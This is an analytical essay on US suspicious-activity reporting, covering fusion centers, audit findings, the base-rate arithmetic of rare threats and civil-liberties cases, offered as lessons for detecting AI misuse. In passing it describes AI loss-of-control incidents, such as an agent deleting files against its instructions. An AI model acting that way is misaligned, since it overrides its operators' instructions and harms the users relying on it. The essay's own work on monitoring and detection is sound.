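# What suspicious-activity reporting by the public shows about detecting dangerous AI misuse

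## How suspicious-activity reporting works, and why rare threats are hard to find

A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a record of behavior that an observer thinks may be a sign that someone is preparing a crime or attack. Governments collect these reports because they have few investigators, while police officers, shopkeepers, security guards and neighbors already see much of what goes on. The best-known system in the United States deals with terrorism and runs through the police. Banks file SARs about suspicious transactions under separate laws.

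People who build, use or study AI systems now face a similar task. They want to learn early about AI misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to prepare or commit serious harm, and about loss-of-control incidents, in which an AI system acts against its operators' instructions or outside its authorized limits. In both policing and AI, many people each see a small part of what is happening, and most of what they see is harmless. Police reporting began almost two decades earlier, and auditors, academics and civil liberties groups have spent much of that time measuring its results.

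### Where the US system came from

Local police encountered several of the hijackers before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Six weeks beforehand, an officer near Washington gave a speeding ticket to Hani Hanjour, who went on to fly a plane into the Pentagon. Other officers had stopped Mohamed Atta and Ziad Jarrah. Atta was wanted on a warrant after missing a court date for driving without a license, but police took no action when they pulled him over again. *Policing Uncertainty* (Stalcup, 2015), which draws on interviews with police and intelligence analysts, found that many officers took these stops personally. One intelligence official told Stalcup, "It is always a local cop who saw something."

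*Terrorism Information Sharing and the Nationwide Suspicious Activity Report Initiative* (2011), a Congressional Research Service report, traces the reporting system to the federal response to the September 11 attacks. The national commission that investigated the attacks blamed, among other things, a failure to share information and "connect the dots". Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which ordered the government to build a "decentralized, distributed, and coordinated" network for sharing terrorism information. In 2007 a national strategy called for a standard way to handle reports of suspicious activity, and the Nationwide Suspicious Activity Reporting Initiative began that year. Stalcup's history begins with police chiefs' associations, which proposed the core of the scheme at a summit in 2002, partly because state officials no longer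 trusted the federal government to do the job. By 2005 there were 25 fusion centers, state or city offices where police and federal agencies pool and analyze threat information. Twelve sites tested the reporting system in 2008 and 2009, and in July 2010 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) appealed to the general public with its "If You See Something, Say Something" campaign.

The traffic stops lend little support to the idea that more reports from more people would have exposed the plot. Police write enormous numbers of speeding tickets, and a ticket is no evidence of terrorism. Hanjour's ticket could have helped only if someone had matched his name to intelligence the government already held, which is an argument for linking records.

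### From observation to FBI assessment

The Nationwide SAR Initiative's criteria sheet for analysts, *Suspicious Activity Reporting Indicators and Examples*, includes an example of a woman who hides in bushes near a port and photographs chemical storage tanks. A passer-by tells the port police. When an officer approaches, the woman runs to a car and speeds off.

*Information Sharing* (2013), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, describes the route a report should follow. Anyone can make a report, including private citizens, company employees, officials and police officers. It goes first to a local police department or a nearby office of a federal agency, where staff review it under their own rules. Small departments may forward most reports with little scrutiny, while big cities may have counterterrorism experts who throw out the ones with no link to terrorism,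 according to the system's rulebook, PM-ISE's *Information Sharing Environment (ISE) Functional Standard (FS) Suspicious Activity Reporting (SAR)* (2009). PM-ISE is the federal office that Congress set up to manage the sharing network. By 2014 the Nationwide SAR Initiative's *A Call to Action* required a supervisor at the receiving agency to review every report before it could go further.

The port police then send their report to a fusion center or to the FBI. An analyst there compares it with a written list of behaviors, asks the Terrorist Screening Center whether the government's watchlist has anything relevant, and searches other records for connections. The analyst then decides whether the behavior is "reasonably indicative" of planning for terrorism or another crime. If the analyst sees a potential link to terrorism, the record becomes a terrorism-related SAR (officially, an ISE-SAR)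 and goes into a database that agencies across the country can search. If not, it stays out of that database, though the fusion center may keep it in its own files.

Suspicious-activity reports are now shared through the FBI's eGuardian system and a common repository attached to it, according to *Reporting Suspicious Activity* (2022), a guide from JCAT, a joint team of the FBI, DHS and the National Counterterrorism Center. The FBI has also opened eGuardian to reports about cyber threats, weapons of mass destruction, counterintelligence and ordinary crime. DHS's *Suspicious Activity Reports*, an entry in the federal data catalog, still described the collection of reports in August 2025.

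The FBI handles the last step, usually through a Joint Terrorism Task Force, a team of federal agents and local officers. According to GAO, the first assessment can find a potential link to terrorism that warrants an investigation, an inconclusive link, or no link.

Each filter in this sequence is a person making a judgment with few facts. Stalcup quotes the official review of the twelve-site trial, which concluded that participants did not clearly agree on what counted as terrorism-related suspicious activity, and that none of them were sure how suspicious something had to be to qualify. Better wording may not solve this problem. A lead analyst told Stalcup, "I don't want a checklist," and explained that a week's worth of incident reports gave a better sense of what was going on than any list did.

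Reviewers see only what the public reports, so the system cannot find a plot that nobody mentioned. Every reviewer also sometimes discards a real lead, so the share of plots that gets through shrinks at each stage. If people report half of all plots, and the local police and the fusion center each pass on 90% of the real leads they receive, the FBI hears of about 40% of plots.

### The arithmetic of rare threats

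How well such a system can work depends on a few quantities. The base rate is the share of all people, accounts or events that really are the threat. Recall is the share of real threats that somebody reports. A false positive is a report about someone or something that turns out to be harmless, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless people who become the subject of a report anyway. Precision, the share of reports that concern a real threat, follows from the others:

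precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [(recall × base rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

The numerator is the real threats that people report, and the denominator is everything they report, including harmless activity.

Imagine a country of 100 million people in which 100 are plotting an attack, a base rate of one in a million. Suppose the public reports half of the plotters, so recall is 50% and the police receive 50 true reports. Suppose people also report 0.1% of everyone else. That adds 0.001 × 99,999,900, or about 100,000, false reports. Precision is therefore 50 ÷ 100,050, or roughly 0.05%, which means about one report in 2,000 identifies a plotter.

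If each report took an hour to read, reading them all would take about 50 people a full year, or one working year for each real plotter reported. An hour is rarely enough to tell whether a report describes a plotter or a tourist with a camera.

These numbers are invented, and they overstate how well the public can tell plotters from harmless people. In the example, people are 500 times as likely to report a given plotter as a given harmless person (50% versus 0.1%). Statisticians call this ratio the positive likelihood ratio, and real prediction tools rarely come near 500. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, found ratios of about 6 to 10 for algorithms that predict these outcomes from medical data.

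Nobody knows the ratio for members of the public who look out for terrorists. To estimate it, researchers would need to know how common the supposed warning signs are among people who never attack anyone, which they cannot learn from studies of terrorists alone. Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *The Base Rate Study*, described the lack of such figures as a consistent problem in the field. They began to fill the gap by asking 2,108 ordinary people about traits and experiences from a codebook on lone-actor terrorists, and comparing the answers with data on 125 such attackers. The two groups differed significantly on several indicators. But if a sign is at all common and the threat is one in a million, the sign can be nearly useless for picking out individuals even when the groups differ significantly.

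By the same formula, if the public reported every plotter instead of half of them, precision would only double, to 0.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate would raise precision far more, and the surest way to cut it is to hear from people who know the plotter personally. A stranger who sees a man loading sacks of fertilizer into a car doesn't know what he plans to do with them. In another example from the Nationwide SAR Initiative, a woman reported that a man had asked to borrow her car to buy fertilizer on top of the 3,000 pounds he already had, because he was going to "make something go boom". A relative or close friend also knows what is normal for him and has seen him change.

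Suppose this knowledge lowers the false-positive rate a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 0.001%. False reports fall from 100,000 to 1,000 while the 50 true ones remain, and a city police force could follow up all 1,050. Precision rises to about 4.8% (50 ÷ 1,050), or one true report in 21.

| Who reports | Plotters reported | Harmless people reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers, who notice half of plotters | 50 | 100,000 | 0.05% |
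| Strangers, who notice every plotter | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Acquaintances, who report half of plotters | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| Acquaintances, who report a fifth of plotters | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% |

The last row covers reluctant acquaintances, who may well keep quiet. According to JCAT's *Enhancing Bystander Reporting To Prevent Terrorism* (2024), families and friends hesitate because they fear betraying someone they love, angering the rest of the family, and sending the person to prison for a long time. They also tend to trust the police less than other bystanders do. In this example, reports from reluctant acquaintances are still about forty times as precise as those from watchful strangers, but 30 more plotters go unreported.

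Investigators can also raise precision by looking at a smaller group in which the threat is more common. The suicide research shows how strong this effect is. If an algorithm with likelihood ratios of 6 to 10 screened the general population, only 0.06% to 0.10% of the people it flagged would die by suicide within a year. Among patients who have just left hospital after harming themselves, 16% do so again within a year, and the same likelihood ratios would make 53% to 66% of warnings about repeat self-harm correct. Matching a report against a watchlist works in the same way, because it narrows the group from everybody with a speeding ticket to the few who also have a file.

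Predicting harm over a shorter period produces more false alarms for each correct prediction, because fewer threats are carried out in a day than in a year. Yet clinicians often have to judge whether a patient is in danger this week, and police want to know whether an attack is imminent. In a modeled example for patients recently discharged from psychiatric care, *Suicide risk assessment* (2026) estimated about 77 false alarms per correct prediction over a year and at least 4,600 over a single day. Asking people to report only imminent threats therefore does not solve the base-rate problem unless they have evidence about timing as well as danger.

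Automated screening has the same problem. In *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror*, the security technologist Schneier (2005) imagined software that scans a trillion emails, calls, purchases and other events a year for signs of ten plots. He assumed it would wrongly flag only 1% of harmless events and miss only one plot in a thousand. It would still raise a billion false alarms for each plot it found, or 27 million a day. This calculation is too harsh because it treats each plot as a single suspicious event. A real plot leaves many traces, and a better system could wait for several before raising an alarm. That would reduce false alarms considerably, but only if plotters' traces form a pattern that harmless people's do not, and Schneier's main point is that terrorism has no such well-defined profile.

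### Reports of intent and reports of events

All these figures depend on treating a report as a guess about whether a person is planning an attack. Many reports are guesses of this kind, in which the observer sees something legal, such as filming, asking questions or buying chemicals, and infers a purpose. Other reports describe something that has already happened, such as a break-in, a theft or a damaged railway switch, and the observer doesn't have to infer anyone's intent.

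The US Nationwide SAR Initiative sorts suspicious behavior into 16 categories. Seven count as "defined criminal activity", including intrusion into restricted areas, theft, sabotage, cyberattacks and spoken or written threats. Reports in the other nine, which include photography, observation, unusual questions and attempts to acquire expertise, need more information before an analyst can share them, because most people who do these things are harmless. In one example, a man walks through a mall filming at waist level, then tells security guards that he was making a video for his brother. His camera also holds footage of a train system. These facts are consistent with both attack planning and an innocent hobby, and studying the footage more closely would not show which it was.

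When an explosives company finds its storage trailer broken open and its detonation equipment missing, the event is also rare, but it has few innocent explanations. *Extreme Rare Events Identification Through Jaynes Inferential Approach* (2021) uses the needle in a haystack to make the general point that a rare thing is hard to find only if it also looks like what surrounds it. Plotters mostly look like other people until late in the plot, while a break-in like this one is easy to distinguish from ordinary events.

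Reports of events usually have a much lower false-positive rate, because both the observer and the next person who reads the report can check whether the event happened. In May 2010, street vendors helped stop a car bombing in Times Square by telling a police officer that smoke was coming from a parked car. They knew nothing about the man who had parked it.

The same case shows that evidence this certain may come too late. The attack was already under way when the vendors saw smoke, and the interdiction (stopping an attack before it is carried out) came with very little time to spare. Evidence of intent is weaker than evidence of an event, but it comes earlier. The most useful events happen during preparation, when police still have time to act, such as a theft of explosives or a probe of a security fence.

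The cause of an event can also be uncertain. Another entry in the criteria sheet describes a break-in at a waterworks where the intruder photographed the chlorine system and a pump failed, but nobody could be certain that the break-in and the pump failure were connected. When someone makes a threat, others can verify that he made it but can only guess whether he intends to carry it out.

Misuse and malfunction of AI also differ in whether there is an event to report or only a clue to someone's purpose. If an AI agent deletes files against its instructions, its user can describe what happened and an engineer can confirm it from the logs. A question to a chatbot about explosives is at most a clue to the person's purpose, and chemistry students and novelists ask similar questions.

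### Four questions for any reporting system

JCAT divides bystanders who might report suspicious activity into family, peers, authority figures such as teachers and doctors, and strangers, including shop staff, bank employees and social media users. Each group sees only part of what a person does. For example, a brother may hear threats but know nothing about the payments that bank employees can see.

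The number of reports is easy to count but doesn't show how many of them matter. In 2011 the Congressional Research Service questioned whether the number of suspicious-activity reports was a relevant measure of success and warned of an "avalanche" of irrelevant or duplicate data. US government audits have since given figures for how many police reports led to investigations. A better measure is what remains after triage, the sorting of reports by urgency, and how much work the sorting took.

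Recall, the share of real plots that the system catches, is the hardest quantity to measure, because a plot that nobody reports usually comes to light only when the attack happens or when the police learn of it some other way. A system with very few false alarms may be good at picking out real threats, or it may be detecting almost nothing.

Schneier pointed out that credit-card companies search their records for fraud with some success, although their systems also raise false alarms. About 1% of cards were stolen and misused each year, ten thousand times the rate of the imagined plotters, and a false alarm led to a phone call to the cardholder. A mistaken terrorism report takes up investigators' time and can bring a harmless person a police visit and a lasting entry in a government database. The person who files the report usually bears none of these consequences, but may face blame or penalties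 for staying silent. That imbalance encourages defensive filing, in which people and companies report doubtful cases mainly to protect themselves.

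## What US government evaluations found about police reports and fusion centers

Between 2010 and 2013, three groups of officials examined how the US system for police reports of suspicious activity was working. The managers of the twelve-site pilot wrote up its results, a Senate subcommittee read what fusion centers were sending to Washington, and GAO audited the national program once it had reached nearly every state. They counted the reports received, the reports that analysts judged to be terrorism-related, and the investigations the FBI opened, but hardly anyone recorded whether those investigations found a plot.

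### The pilot of 2008 and 2009

The twelve pilot sites, a mix of state agencies and big-city police departments, ran the new procedure from October 2008 to September 2009. The pilot's managers asked each site how many SARs it had received, how many its analysts judged terrorism-related, and how many investigations, arrests and convictions followed. The *Final Report* (2010) singled out two state sites that had screened their reports effectively.

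Florida's analysts reviewed 5,727 SARs and found 12 that were terrorism-related, or about one in 480. Virginia's reviewed 347 and found 7, or about one in 50. This tenfold difference probably comes from how the reports were collected, not from how many of the people reported were terrorists. Most of Florida's SARs predated the pilot, and police across the state had been entering tips into a single database under older rules. The share of reports that analysts keep depends heavily on which reports others submit.

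The label indicates only a potential link to terrorism, so neither rate measures precision. Analysts may also have discarded a real threat among the other 6,055.

A companion summary, PM-ISE's *Nationwide Suspicious Activity Reporting Initiative Status Report* (2010), gives figures from an unnamed agency where trained officers had filed more than 2,100 SARs. Those reports led to 167 referrals to the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Force (about 8% of the reports), 26 local terrorism cases and 50 arrests for other crimes. Training may explain part of the gap with Florida, although the comparison is loose because a referral and a terrorism-related label are different decisions. A report that is a false positive for terrorism may still be useful to police if it leads to an arrest for another crime.

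Most sites could not say what their reports had led to. Several could not count the SARs they received, because they had no software to track them or because local police had already screened out others before passing them on. Of the five sites that could trace some results, four counted federal investigations, and only two could report on investigations that led to arrests or convictions. In Washington, DC, four SARs led to the arrest of a person responsible for 25 bomb threats.

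All five sites were in big cities. According to the *Final Report*, fusion center staff in such cities worked more closely with the officers and detectives who followed up the reports. Florida's state center reviewed every tip every 90 days to check that someone had fully investigated it, but it had no way to find out which reports the FBI had acted on.

PM-ISE nevertheless concluded that the pilot had "a clear, positive impact" on local counterterrorism. Its evidence was mostly examples. In one, a member of the public gave a tip to a police department that was not in the pilot but had received guidance from a pilot site. The department passed the tip to the fusion center, which sent it to the FBI, where it supplied a key link in an existing investigation. PM-ISE thought the department might previously have ignored such a tip.

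This is how the designers hoped the system would work, and the tip helped because the FBI already had a case to connect it to. But an agency that promotes a program will choose its best examples, and PM-ISE did not compare the pilot sites with similar places that had kept their old procedures. It also acknowledged that it could not measure the benefit of sharing reports between sites. Agencies had to adopt approved privacy policies before they could share reports, which took so long that most shared them for only a few months or less. The pilot showed that police departments could run the procedure, but nobody had shown that it found terrorists by March 2010, when the Department of Justice opened an office to extend it nationwide.

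### Reports and investigations after the national launch

In its 2013 audit, GAO found that the running total of terrorism-related SARs available in the national systems had risen from 3,256 in January 2010 to 27,855 in October 2012. The table below lists these totals alongside the number of investigations the FBI opened based on such reports. Federal fiscal years end on September 30, so each October total is close to a year-end figure.

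| Fiscal year | Terrorism-related SARs available at year's end | Net increase | FBI investigations based on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 7,062 | 3,806 (since January) | 295 |
| 2011 | 19,729 | 12,667 | 475 |
| 2012 | 27,855 | 8,126 | 517 (to September 8) |

Much of the growth in reports came from the program's expansion. By early 2013, 74 of the 78 fusion centers could share reports, and about 290,000 of the country's 800,000 frontline officers had received training, typically a 15-minute video. Some of the reports were also old, since a sample of terrorism-related SARs that DHS later took went back to January 2007, a year before either national database began operating. The increase therefore does not show that Americans were seeing more suspicious activity or that terrorists were becoming more active. The most common category was observation or surveillance, which is usually innocent.

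Over the three years, the FBI opened 1,287 investigations. Dividing these by the 27,855 reports gives 4.6%. The system's precision is probably lower, because the FBI opens an investigation to find out whether there is a real threat, and many investigations find nothing. If one in a hundred of these investigations uncovered a real plot, precision would be about 0.05%. If one in ten did, it would be about 0.5%. The published figures are consistent with either.

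The figure of 27,855 also leaves out the reports that analysts rejected. It would include Florida's 12 terrorism-related SARs but not the other 5,715 reports that the state's analysts had to read. If every state had judged the same share of reports to be terrorism-related as Virginia did, the national total would have come from about 1.4 million original reports. At Florida's rate, it would have come from about 13 million. Two sites are a poor basis for a national estimate, and Florida's backlog makes its rate especially doubtful, but local agencies almost certainly handled far more reports than the official total.

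The number of new investigations can also understate the value of the reports. Some reports add a detail to a case that is already open, and several reports about the same person may lead to one investigation. GAO describes one of the more useful reports, which a count of new investigations would miss. In July 2011, two Marines in Seattle reported that a driver had looked at their government license plate and then tried to run them off the road. The FBI already had a related investigation, which showed that the driver had recently been in contact with a man charged in a foiled plot against a military facility in the city. Police arrested the driver that September, and prosecutors charged him with assaulting the Marines.

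The Washington Post published another count in December 2010, based on FBI figures. The bureau's classified Guardian database then held 161,948 suspicious-activity files, most of them from the FBI's own offices. State and local agencies had sent 7,197 reports through eGuardian, a linked unclassified system. Of these, 103 had become full investigations, which had produced at least five arrests and no convictions. Another 365, more than three times as many, had added information to existing cases.

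The Post reported 103 investigations, far fewer than the 295 that the FBI later gave GAO for fiscal 2010 alone. The most likely explanation is that the Post counted only full investigations, while GAO's total included preliminary ones. That total may also include reports that reached the bureau by other routes. The number of "investigations" that resulted from public and police reports can vary severalfold with the definition, so comparing published figures from different years could easily suggest a false trend.

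### Why the FBI did not feel overloaded

None of the officials whom GAO interviewed at seven of the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces thought the reporting system had overloaded them with irrelevant information, although the Congressional Research Service had warned of an "avalanche". Officials at five said the process generally worked well, and officials at four said it had brought them more reports from state and local agencies. GAO had not chosen the seven task forces at random and warned against generalizing from them. Still, these officials had to deal with the reports, so their answer counts against the simplest criticism, that the system overloads investigators.

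The numbers make their answer plausible. Between January 2010 and October 2012 the national systems gained 24,599 terrorism-related SARs, or about 745 a month. The FBI had task forces in 103 cities, so each received about seven a month on average. A team of investigators can look into that many, though New York would have received many more than Reno.

Task forces had a light load because fusion centers and local police had already rejected most of the reports. GAO did not measure how much time that screening took. The light load also doesn't show that the remaining reports were good, since a task force could check seven harmless people a month without feeling overloaded.

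FBI officials were worried about receiving too little information. Officials at headquarters and at all seven task forces told GAO that some fusion centers might be forwarding only the reports that met the formal criteria for a terrorism-related SAR, which were narrower than the FBI's own guidelines. The criteria left out, for example, some information about terrorist financing and the whereabouts of known suspects. One state fusion center had sent its task force about 270 potentially terrorism-related reports in 16 months, though only about 10% of them met the criteria. When GAO asked seven centers what they did with reports that didn't meet the criteria, three said they always or usually passed them on, three said they sometimes did, and one said it never did because its privacy policy forbade it.

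Officials at three of the seven centers said they might also investigate an incident before passing a report on, and one explained that a little investigation helped the center judge whether the incident was worth reporting. This is a reasonable way to reduce false positives, but the FBI feared that a center might dismiss a real lead or disturb an investigation it did not know about. The FBI may have evidence the center lacks that makes a weak report important.

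Reports also went missing because the government ran two overlapping databases. Fusion centers could enter a report in the Shared Spaces network, in the FBI's eGuardian, or in both. In November 2011, officials believed that more than 1,000 terrorism-related SARs were in Shared Spaces but not in eGuardian. A year later, the FBI and the centers had accounted for 700 to 800 of them but could not confirm that the FBI had ever received the remaining 200 to 300. The system could therefore lose recall even after the public and the police had noticed an activity, written it down and judged it relevant.

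### What DHS counted as useful

The best official figure for the quality of the reports came from DHS, whose intelligence office evaluated 3,044 terrorism-related SARs filed between January 2007 and December 2011 and judged 69% of them useful or potentially useful for intelligence products. The share rose from 66% in 2008 to 72% in 2011. According to GAO, officials running the national program took this as evidence that the reports were high quality.

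To decide if a report was "useful", DHS looked at whether it met the formal criteria, had information that would help identify a person or place, and described the incident in detail. DHS did not check whether the people in the reports were dangerous, so a careful report about a tourist filming a bridge could pass.

This standard is still useful. An analyst who wants to know whether several people have tried to enter similar power plants needs dates, places and descriptions, and a vague report doesn't help even if it concerns a real plotter. Some agencies did use the reports to look for patterns. New Jersey's fusion center, for instance, published quarterly reviews of trends in suspicious activity.

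The other 31%, about 940 reports in the sample, are harder to defend because they had already passed through the system as terrorism-related and still did not meet a fairly low standard. The improvement from 66% to 72% suggests that training or experience helped somewhat, but the change is small and could also have come from new agencies that joined with better records.

### The Senate inquiry into fusion centers

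In October 2012 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a much harsher assessment. After a two-year bipartisan inquiry, it concluded that DHS's work with fusion centers had not produced significant useful information for federal counterterrorism intelligence, according to a press release from Senator Tom Coburn's office. Coburn, the subcommittee's senior Republican, who had started the inquiry, said the centers had "too often wasted money and stepped on Americans' civil liberties." FCW's *Panel hits DHS on fusion centers* (2012) reported that the subcommittee called some of the information "shoddy".

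The subcommittee reviewed 610 draft intelligence reports that came out of fusion centers from April 2009 through April 2010, not SARs themselves. Federal officials working with the centers wrote these drafts to pass local information on to intelligence agencies in Washington. A draft could draw on a SAR, but also on an arrest or a border search, and many dealt with smuggling of drugs, cash or people. A SAR with a possible link to terrorism could also reach the FBI without anyone at DHS writing an intelligence report about it.

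DHS never published 188 of the 610 drafts. Reviewers rejected some because they contained nothing useful and others because they might have broken rules that protect privacy and civil liberties. Of the 386 unclassified reports that DHS published, the subcommittee found only 94 with any connection to terrorism. Most of those came out months after DHS had received the information, and more than a quarter seemed to duplicate a faster FBI process. The subcommittee found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to disrupt an active plot.

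DHS had publicly credited fusion centers with helping to uncover terrorist plans, including a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012). The subcommittee reviewed four cases that DHS had presented as successes, including the subway plot and the attempted bombing in Times Square, and found that DHS's claims did not always fit the facts. No fusion center had made a clear contribution of its own that helped catch a terrorist or stop a plot in any of the four cases. Some centers had assisted investigators, but an ordinary police department could have given the same help.

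DHS called the subcommittee's report outdated and inaccurate, and said it focused on the information the program produced while ignoring how local governments benefited from working with federal intelligence officials, according to Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers*. The subcommittee's parent body, the Senate Homeland Security Committee, denounced the findings and said fusion centers had played a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases," Dansky (2012) reported for the American Civil Liberties Union.

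DHS reasonably objected that the sample was old. The newest drafts were more than two years old when the report appeared, and the sample ended just as the national SAR program was starting. DHS was also right that intelligence reports to Washington were only one part of a fusion center's work, which included helping local police with ordinary crime. But DHS had justified the centers to the public partly by the terrorist plots they had helped to uncover, and better relations with local government do not support that claim. The department also could not say precisely what these benefits had cost, since its estimates of federal spending on the centers ranged from less than $300 million to $1.4 billion.

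The inquiry also shows that success stories are unreliable evidence that the police system works. An agency can truthfully say that it "supported" an investigation when it looked up an address after the FBI had already identified the suspect. Judging whether a report or a center made a difference requires knowing what information investigators already had and what they would have done without the help. The subcommittee could attempt this for four cases because it had the power to demand documents and interview officials.

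### Feedback and unmeasured results

People who send in reports can improve only if they learn which ones mattered. Officials at all seven fusion centers that GAO visited, and at all five local police agencies, said it was important to hear what happened to their reports. They said feedback would show officers what to look for, help them keep reports accurate and encourage them to keep reporting. The FBI posted the results of its first assessment in eGuardian, but executives and analysts at four of the seven centers did not know this, and two of the five police agencies had no eGuardian account.

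In February 2010, PM-ISE recommended formal arrangements for feedback, partly so that everyone involved would be told when new evidence showed that a report was unrelated to terrorism and would stop relying on it. Three years later, the national program office had still not set these up. Its officials told GAO that they thought it best to let each fusion center decide for itself. Without such notice, police elsewhere could go on suspecting a person who had been cleared, and false positives could distort analysts' later searches for patterns.

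GAO made five recommendations, and the government carried out four, according to GAO's later record. In January 2014 the program adopted eGuardian as its only platform for sharing terrorism-related SARs, so reports no longer sat in one database and not the other. Users also received automatic feedback from the FBI, which said it told them about this during training. The program began surveying frontline officers about their training, including a second survey three months afterward.

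The fifth recommendation was to measure what difference the reports made, for instance by counting arrests, convictions or thwarted threats. The Department of Justice agreed to it in 2013. In May 2014 the FBI and DHS said they had introduced a monthly report more focused on results, but it had no measures of this kind. In August 2017 FBI officials told GAO that they could not connect SARs to outcomes without manually examining cases across several computer systems, and that building a way to do it electronically was not a priority. GAO then closed the recommendation as not implemented, ten years after the reporting initiative began.

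GAO acknowledged that measuring the prevention of terrorism is hard, but pointed to US Customs and Border Protection, which had developed measures of how well it picked out cargo shipments that might contain terrorist weapons. Customs has a somewhat easier task, since an inspector can open a container and see whether the suspicion was right. An investigator who finds nothing on a suspect may have the wrong person, or may have come too early or frightened the suspect off.

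The FBI could have learned much more without a new computer system by examining a random sample of investigations by hand. Suppose staff had taken 300 of the 1,287 investigations from fiscal years 2010 to 2012 and spent a working day tracing each one, which would have occupied one person for a little over a year. If none of the 300 had uncovered a plot, they could have been about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the investigations had done so. (When a random sample of *n* cases contains no successes, the upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, here 3 ÷ 300, or 1%.) If the sample had contained plots that a report exposed, they would have been far better evidence for the program than a rising count of reports.

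A similar sample of reports that the fusion centers had rejected would have shown how many of the people in them later came to the FBI's attention in some other way. To measure recall, a researcher has to start with attacks and foiled plots and check whether anyone had reported the people behind them.

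## Who gets reported: bias and civil liberties

The federal audits counted reports and investigations but included little about the people in them. That evidence comes from a lawsuit, public-records requests, leaked files and a series of audits in Los Angeles. It shows that some observers treated a person's religion or apparent origin as grounds for suspicion, but it is much harder to establish how often this happened.

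### Where an observer's assumptions enter

Under the Los Angeles police's 2012 rules, which followed the federal criteria, photographing a building counted as suspicious if done "in a manner that would arouse suspicion in a reasonable person." Watching a building counted if the observer's interest went beyond that of a tourist or an engineer. But a security guard who sees a man with binoculars usually can't tell whether he is a tourist or an engineer. The guard may rely on the man's clothes, beard or accent to guess, so two people can do the same thing and only one of them will end up in a police file.

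Analysts make assumptions too. According to *Ending Fusion Center Abuses* (2022), one fusion center director told researchers that he would treat a SAR with "anything" to do with "foreign nationals" as a potentially serious indicator of terrorism. At his center, the label "terrorism-related" would have depended partly on whether the person was foreign. The paper is by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute that campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance.

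Once a report with that label enters eGuardian, copies go to a classified FBI system and to DHS. The FBI may then visit the person or question relatives and neighbors. A man named Bergman told the public radio station WMKY (2013) that an agent who had already contacted him called again a year later about another report. The agent knew Bergman wasn't a threat but could not close the file without asking whether he held "any ill will toward the United States".

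A report can stay on file for decades after the suspicion ends. Documents the ACLU obtained by suing the FBI show that fusion centers objected to the 30-year retention period for eGuardian reports, and that the FBI cut it to five years, plus five in an archive. GAO found in 2013 that the FBI still kept the reports elsewhere for at least another 30 years.

### Gill v. Department of Justice

In July 2014 five Californians sued the Department of Justice and PM-ISE over the reporting standard. None of them had been charged with a crime. The ACLU of Northern California's *Gill v. DOJ (Challenge to Federal Suspicious Activity Reporting)* describes what each was doing when he attracted attention:

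- Wiley Gill, a university custodian and convert to Islam, may have been playing a video game when police searched his home without a warrant. The resulting report mentioned his beard, his "pious demeanor" and his potential access to flight simulators.
- Tariq Razak was looking for a job center inside a train station and waiting for his mother, who was wearing a headscarf. The report described a Middle Eastern man studying the entrances and exits. His family is from Pakistan.
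- Khaled Ibrahim, an Egyptian American, tried to buy computers in bulk for his employer.
- James Prigoff, a well-known photographer then aged 76, was taking pictures of a painted gas tank in Boston in 2004. An FBI agent later came to his home in Sacramento.
- Aaron Conklin, an amateur photographer, was outside an oil refinery. Sheriff's deputies searched his camera and car and told him he would go on a watchlist.

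The reports on Gill and Razak openly mention religion or apparent ethnicity. The two photographers' cases show a different problem, which is that criteria this broad can cover anyone with a camera.

The plaintiffs relied on a federal regulation that allows police to keep criminal intelligence about a person only if they have "reasonable suspicion" that the person is involved in crime. SARs need only be "reasonably indicative" of preparation for terrorism or another crime, which both sides agreed is a lower standard. The plaintiffs argued that the government had set this lower standard arbitrarily and should have invited public comment first.

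The plaintiffs lost in the district court in 2017. In January 2019, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the standard in *Wiley Gill v. DOJ*. The judges held that the government didn't have to invite public comment, because analysts kept wide discretion over what to share. They also accepted that SARs could fall outside the regulation, because the reports were meant to help police decide whether to gather more information. The plaintiffs did not appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Gill v. Department of Justice*.

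The outcome provides little evidence about bias because the plaintiffs challenged only how the government made the rule. The court never considered whether the program was unconstitutional or discriminatory. It did acknowledge that some SARs, including those about the plaintiffs, fell short of reasonable suspicion. Such reports therefore did pass through the system, but lawyers chose the five cases, so we can't infer from them how common such reports were.

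The government's lawyer told the appeal judges that an innocent piece of information could be "the missing piece" of a larger puzzle, Courthouse News reported. This happened in Seattle, where the two Marines' report of a hostile driver mattered because the FBI already had a related case. But that argument would justify keeping any fact about anyone, and the government has never measured how often an innocent detail turns out to matter.

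### Released and leaked files

The ACLU obtained about 1,700 reports from the fusion center in Sacramento through a records request and another 100 through a lawsuit by photographers, according to CBS News. *The Government is Spying on You* (Mass, 2013), an ACLU article, quoted some of the worst. In one, a police sergeant reported a Middle Eastern doctor in his neighborhood whom he described as "very unfriendly". Others were about Middle Eastern men buying pallets of water, an art professor photographing industrial buildings, and a planned protest against police violence.

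The ACLU, a critic of the program, picked these examples from about 1,800 reports. They prove that police wrote down such things and that fusion centers held the reports, but analysts may have later declined to share some of them nationally. The ACLU published examples rather than a rate for the collection, which someone could have calculated by coding every report by behavior and ethnicity.

The sergeant's report also complicates the case for relying on people who know the suspect, because personal knowledge improves a report only if it is relevant. He lived on the doctor's street and had plenty of opportunity to observe the doctor, but he reported only a dislike.

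In June 2020 hackers released 269 gigabytes of data from a fusion center contractor, covering 251 police agencies. According to *A Course Correction for Homeland Security*, another Brennan Center report (Patel, Levinson-Waldman and Panduranga, 2022), the files showed that Maine's fusion center had tracked racial justice protests and a vigil held by a community group promoting diversity. The center also warned police about paid rioters, a claim that originated on a satirical website. Because the agencies did not choose what to release, these files are less open to official editing than records released on request. But researchers still picked out the striking documents, most of which were bulletins about events and movements. These documents are good evidence that particular centers monitored lawful protest, but weak evidence about the typical SAR.

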